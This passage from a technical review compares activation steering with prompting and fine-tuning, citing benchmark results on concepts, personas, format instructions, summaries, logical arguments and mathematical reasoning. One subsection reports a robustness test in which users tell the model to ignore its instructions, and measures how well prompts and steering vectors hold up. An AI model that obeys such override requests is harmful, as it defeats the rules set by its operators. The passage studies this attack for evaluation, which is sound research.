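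On 512 problems, the team compared steering once before the first calculation, steering before every calculation, and also steering after each new or restored set of numbers. Steering more often changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. Steering also changed the length of the reasoning and how often the model backtracked, so it was affecting the computation.

The failure makes sense if the signal describes the current position without indicating a better move. Once the model is at a dead end, steering its activations towards "still reachable" doesn't make the target reachable from the remaining numbers. The model would need to go back and choose a different calculation, and a single vector for all problems can't specify which one because that depends on the numbers in each problem. Similarly, in the stories based on *Typhoon*, strong steering made the activations look clean to a probe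 while the text got worse.

This seriously challenges the idea that a reliable probe for good reasoning will also provide a good steering vector. Nwadike and colleagues also point out that earlier work has improved accuracy by reducing excessive reflection and switching between approaches. Their directly trained vector could in principle have produced such a change, but it gave no reliable gain in ChainSearch.

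The tests can't rule out small benefits. For the vector that corrected five answers and spoiled three, a rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.9. Larger models might also represent more general strategies that a fixed vector could strengthen. Testing this would require problems with equally exact labels for each step, because a final score alone wouldn't show whether steering improved the model's choice of moves or only gave it more attempts.

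## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is rarely the only way to change a model's behaviour. A user can write an instruction in the prompt, and anyone with access to the weights can fine-tune the model on examples. Steering is therefore worth its side effects only where it controls the behaviour better, damages the answers less or costs less to run than prompting or fine-tuning.

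### What a fair comparison needs

The two methods being compared should target the same behaviour and produce outputs of similar length and equal coherence. Researchers should choose the steering strength using different examples from the ones they test on, and should also test unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic.

Few studies do all of this. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that many studies cover only a few behaviours, such as sentiment, safety and personas.

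### AxBench and its changing ranking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on a much wider range of targets. It used 500 concepts, taken from automatic labels of SAE latents, for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the concept "terms related to online gambling and casinos", a model might have to list the minor houses of *A Song of Ice and Fire* while mentioning slot machines and roulette.

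For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training answers that contained it, and also a prompt asking for it. The models then answered ten ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens. The team tried 14 steering strengths, used five instructions to pick the best one, and scored the other five. A judge rated concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f) from 0 to 2, and the overall score was

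3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any scale scores 0.

Prompting had the highest average score, at 0.894. LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations at a few layers, scored 0.741, and LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, scored 0.615. ReFT-r1, a trained vector, scored 0.543, the highest of the methods the team classed as steering. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165.

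The team classified LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it leaves the weights unchanged, and a later benchmark classifies it as steering. The result that fine-tuning beats steering therefore depends partly on how we classify the methods. The large gap between prompting and simple vectors remains under either classification.

Much of the same team later narrowed the gap with a training method called RePS, described by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. RePS uses pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the model prefer the answer with the concept, and removing its direction from the activations makes the model prefer the other. On the layer-20 concepts, RePS and other later methods compare with the original ones as follows:

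| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoReFT, original training | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoReFT, trained with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| Single vector, trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer trains a separate network to produce a vector from a written description of the concept. A-PSR, which learns to copy the effect of a prompt, scored highest on both models.

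These wins over prompting all come from answers of at most 128 tokens, which may put prompting at a disadvantage. When Wu and colleagues let prompted Gemma models write longer answers, the models' scores rose, with the highest average at a limit of 768 tokens. At that limit, prompting scored higher than the RePS vector on both Gemma 3 12B (1.486 to 1.230) and Gemma 3 27B (1.547 to 1.269).

Another feature of AxBench favours prompting. For concepts from mathematics or code, the training data contained answers to mathematical or coding questions, but the test used general instructions. Trained vectors therefore had to work on a kind of question they weren't trained on. Prompting avoided this problem because it needs no training. The team corrected this for the Gemma 3 models, and prompting still performed better.

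SAE latents also do better than the original result suggests. *Steering LLMs?* relabelled them using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and several groups of latents then scored close to LoRA on Gemma 2 9B. But this is not a like-for-like comparison, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts, and the new, simpler labels also improved prompting, which remained ahead.

### Copying what a prompt does

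*Steer Like the LLM*, the source of A-PSR, treats a prompt as a form of steering. A model that has read an instruction to flatter the user has different activations at every later token. We can measure the difference by running the model twice on exactly the same response:

Δᵢ = (activation at token i with the instruction) − (activation at token i without it)

These differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, so it can't reproduce that pattern. The paper's method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), calculates a strength from each token's own activation:

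h ← h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · v

Training sets w, b and v. If h · w + b is 3 at one token and −2 at another, then at α = 1 the method adds 3v at the first token and nothing at the second. S-PSR does this at one layer and A-PSR at every layer. In the version that did best on AxBench, training minimizes the difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones.

For personas, the researchers trained only on prompted answers that a judge found coherent and on target. This lets the copy avoid some of the prompt's failures and potentially do better than the prompt itself. They then steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and adjusted α until the answers were as coherent as those from prompting. The average trait scores, out of 100, were:

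| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

This comparison is one of the fairest available because it holds coherence equal. A-PSR slightly beat prompting on both Llama models and clearly beat it on Qwen. Constant steering at all layers did about as well, so varying the strength from token to token was not essential. Varying it mattered more at a single layer, where it raised the score by 9 to 25 points over a constant vector trained the same way.

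Copying worked less well for precise instructions about format. With 12 types of instruction from IFEval, the percentages of answers that complied were:

| Model | Prompting | A-PSR | S-PSR and prompting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Here the researchers trained both PSR versions to make successful answers more likely, since matching the prompted activations usually worked less well. For some types of instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction per layer can't reproduce all of the prompt's effects.

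Five of the 12 types contain details such as a number. A vector for "several sections" can't specify whether the user wants two or three. On the other seven types, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. Combining a prompt with S-PSR gave much better compliance than prompting alone, but coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

### Losses that the behaviour score misses

A method can get the top score on AxBench while making the model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak, because the score covers only the concept, relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and safety. They also compared a range of steering strengths instead of one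 setting per method.

On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger combined side effects. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 after scaling. Trained methods generally balanced concept expression against side effects better than simple ones such as difference of means. With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but fluency and relevance declined more.

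The conclusion depends on how the team combined the side effects into one number. Someone who only needs short creative answers might accept worse performance in mathematics in exchange for a stronger effect. But the AxBench results alone don't show that A-PSR is a better general replacement for a prompt.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found much larger losses with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that selects and adjusts SAE latents to match a written request. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason through 171 MMLU questions in 14 styles, such as humorous, technical or empathetic. GPT-4o mini judged style and coherence on scales with a maximum of 5:

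| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Accuracy fell most when the model was steered towards styles that rarely appear in exam answers. Steering the 8B model towards humour cut its accuracy to 32.2%, compared with 60.8% for a concise style.

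This comparison does not match prompting and steering on either effect or coherence. Prompting changed the average style by only 0.20 points on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B model, so we would expect it to do little harm. Sprejer and colleagues also used the strength that Auto Steer chose, without looking for a weaker setting that did less damage. The results show that Auto Steer is harmful at the strength it chooses, but not that any steering with the same effect would do as much harm.

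### Summaries of different lengths

Simple vectors compare better with prompting when used to adjust a summary. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used difference-of-means vectors to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries from 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat dialogues in up to 50 tokens, news articles in up to 150 and scientific papers in up to 300.

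Steering controlled small models more strongly than prompting did, but the two were about equal in larger models. In Llama 3 1B's news summaries, the average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. Steering with the neutral prompt raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

Prompting had almost no effect on summary quality. Steering at strengths above 2 seriously damaged quality in every model, though less in larger ones. As strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, then fell into loops of related words. Sentiment steering caused more invention than readability steering. Invented facts are a particularly serious problem in a summary because they can make it wrong while it still reads well.

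Steering needed less strength when combined with a matching prompt. To shift Gemma 3 12B's average sentiment by about 0.5, steering needed a strength of about 1.5 alone but only 0.5 with the prompt. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths. The format tests with S-PSR also favour using both, but Auto Steer with a prompt still lost far more accuracy than the prompt alone. The benefit of combining them probably depends on lowering the steering strength to account for the prompt's effect.

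### When a user tries to cancel the instruction

A prompt is text, so later text can contradict it. Wu and colleagues tested this with the RePS vector and 20 behaviours that the model had to avoid, such as using emojis. They either placed an instruction before the user's message or steered against the behaviour. The user then asked the model to ignore its instructions. The scores again run from 0 to 2:

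| Model | Instruction, no attack | Instruction, attack | Steering, no attack | Steering, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.769 | 0.427 | 1.104 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.774 | 0.275 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

Under attack, steering lost about 20% of its score, while the instruction lost roughly half or more. The scores without an attack slightly overstate steering's effectiveness, because the team chose the steering strength on that test. Moving the instruction after the user's message lowered its scores under attack further, to 0.171 and 0.135.

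On the 12B model, the instruction suppressed ordinary AxBench concepts better than the RePS vector when there was no attack, scoring 1.297 against 1.035. Steering did better on fixed rules, and its advantage was largest when other text opposed those rules. Opposing text may also explain why some prompts become less effective in long conversations.

### Steering and fine-tuning on logic problems

Most comparisons of steering with fine-tuning concern style or content. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) compares them on a reasoning error. Language models often accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are flowers" is invalid, even though roses are flowers.

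The team trained a small network at each of several middle layers to predict what the activation would be if letters replaced the words, as in "All X need Y". Steering first runs the model normally to get this prediction, â, then runs it again and mixes â into the activation at each token:

h ← (1 − αₜ)·h + αₜ·â

The strength αₜ rises steadily from 0 at the start of the argument to its maximum at the end. The score multiplies accuracy by 1 minus the gap between arguments where logic agrees with common knowledge and arguments where it doesn't. A model with 90% accuracy on the former and 60% on the latter would score 75% × 0.7 = 52.5%. On English problems, the scores were:

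| Model | Unsteered | Chain-of-thought prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 98.6 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.3 | 83.1 | 95.8 | 97.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 | 86.8 | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 88.1 | 96.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 63.9 | 76.2 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

Steering did better than fine-tuning on three models and worse on three others, usually by a small margin. Both did much better than chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. The steering results are averages over three splits of the data, while the paper describes the fine-tuning and chain-of-thought results as coming from one split, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better.

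Maraia and colleagues also tested other languages after training only on English. Steering scored slightly higher than fine-tuning on average, but its average covers six models and the fine-tuning average covers only three. On the three models tested with both methods, fine-tuning leads 85.4 to 83.5 in six widely used languages and 66.9 to 63.8 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

The steering networks also learned from labels that marked each argument as valid or invalid. Training moved their predictions towards abstract arguments with the same label and away from those with the opposite label. The networks may therefore have learned to classify the arguments themselves and supplied the result to the model. The test shows that steering can match fine-tuning on this task, but this method also needs training data and is much more complex than adding a fixed vector. The test scores only whether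 the model correctly labels an argument valid or invalid, so it provides no evidence about long reasoning.

### Steering a base model towards trained reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, come closest to comparing steering with training over longer reasoning. They paired base models, which have had no reasoning training, with reasoning models built from them. Their hybrid writes each solution as follows:

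1. The base model and the reasoning model both predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, a small SAE on the reasoning model's activations identifies the kind of step it is taking, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
4. The hybrid adds the steering vector for that kind of step to the base model, which then chooses the token. A small network sets the strength.

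Each pair has only 5 to 15 vectors. The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that steering closes. For three of the nine pairs, the accuracies were:

| Reasoning model | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | GSM8K | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| | MATH-500 | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% |
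| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct solutions. Across four such pairs and three tests, steering only 5% to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap. For the two larger pairs, steering closed 88% to 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on harder mathematics.

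The R1 Distill models learned by imitating another model's written solutions. The paper reports a recovery of 11% for them, which matches its results only if we include QwQ 32B, which had both kinds of training. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation adds new ones. Their results support this, but they acknowledge that the explanation may instead be that their vectors capture the distilled models' behaviour less well.

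Both the choice of vector and when it was applied mattered. For two reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, but choosing randomly among the same vectors closed only 20% to 28%. Steering with random directions reduced accuracy below that of the base model. Steering at random tokens closed 28% of the gap for the larger pair and reduced accuracy for the smaller one. These results fit the failure of single vectors in ChainSearch, where the right next move depended on the problem.

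The hybrid needs the trained reasoning model to run at every token to decide when and how to steer, so it isn't a lower-compute substitute for training. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors can't contain the answers themselves. But if steering acts on 100 tokens of a solution, the reasoning model has made 100 choices about how the solution should continue. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what training changes than about what steering can do alone.

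### Short answers and long reasoning

None of these comparisons covers the reasoning chains of 12,000 tokens or more that reasoning models write on competition problems. The original AxBench tests and the summaries cover short answers, and the Auto Steer study includes written reasoning only on multiple-choice questions. The hybrid models could write up to 2,048 tokens. The prefix-steering tests allowed 4,096 for mathematics but scored the format of the final line. In 20-turn conversations and the *Typhoon* stories, the best steering methods followed their targets better than prompting did but damaged the text more.

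| Task | Output length | Winner | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including a concept, original AxBench | Up to 128 tokens | Prompting | A prompt of about 93 tokens on average, in a rerun by Bao and colleagues |
| Including a concept, later AxBench methods on Gemma 2 | Up to 128 tokens | Steering with A-PSR | Larger side effects in wider tests |
| Including a concept, Gemma 3 | Up to 768 tokens | Prompting | Weaker when users try to cancel the instruction |
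| Personas at equal coherence | Free-form answers | Steering with A-PSR, narrowly on two of three models | Training and edits at every layer |
| Format instructions | Free-form answers | Prompting and steering together | Up to 6 points of coherence |
| Style while answering exam questions | Reasoning on multiple-choice questions | Auto Steer for style, prompting for accuracy | Auto Steer loses 13 to 20 points of accuracy |
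| Summaries | Up to 50, 150 or 300 tokens | Both together at moderate strength | Invented facts and repetition at high strength |
| Judging logical arguments | A verdict | Steering and fine-tuning about equal | Labelled data for both, and two passes for steering |
| Mathematics with a steered base model | Up to 2,048 tokens | The trained reasoning model | Steering needs the trained model running alongside |
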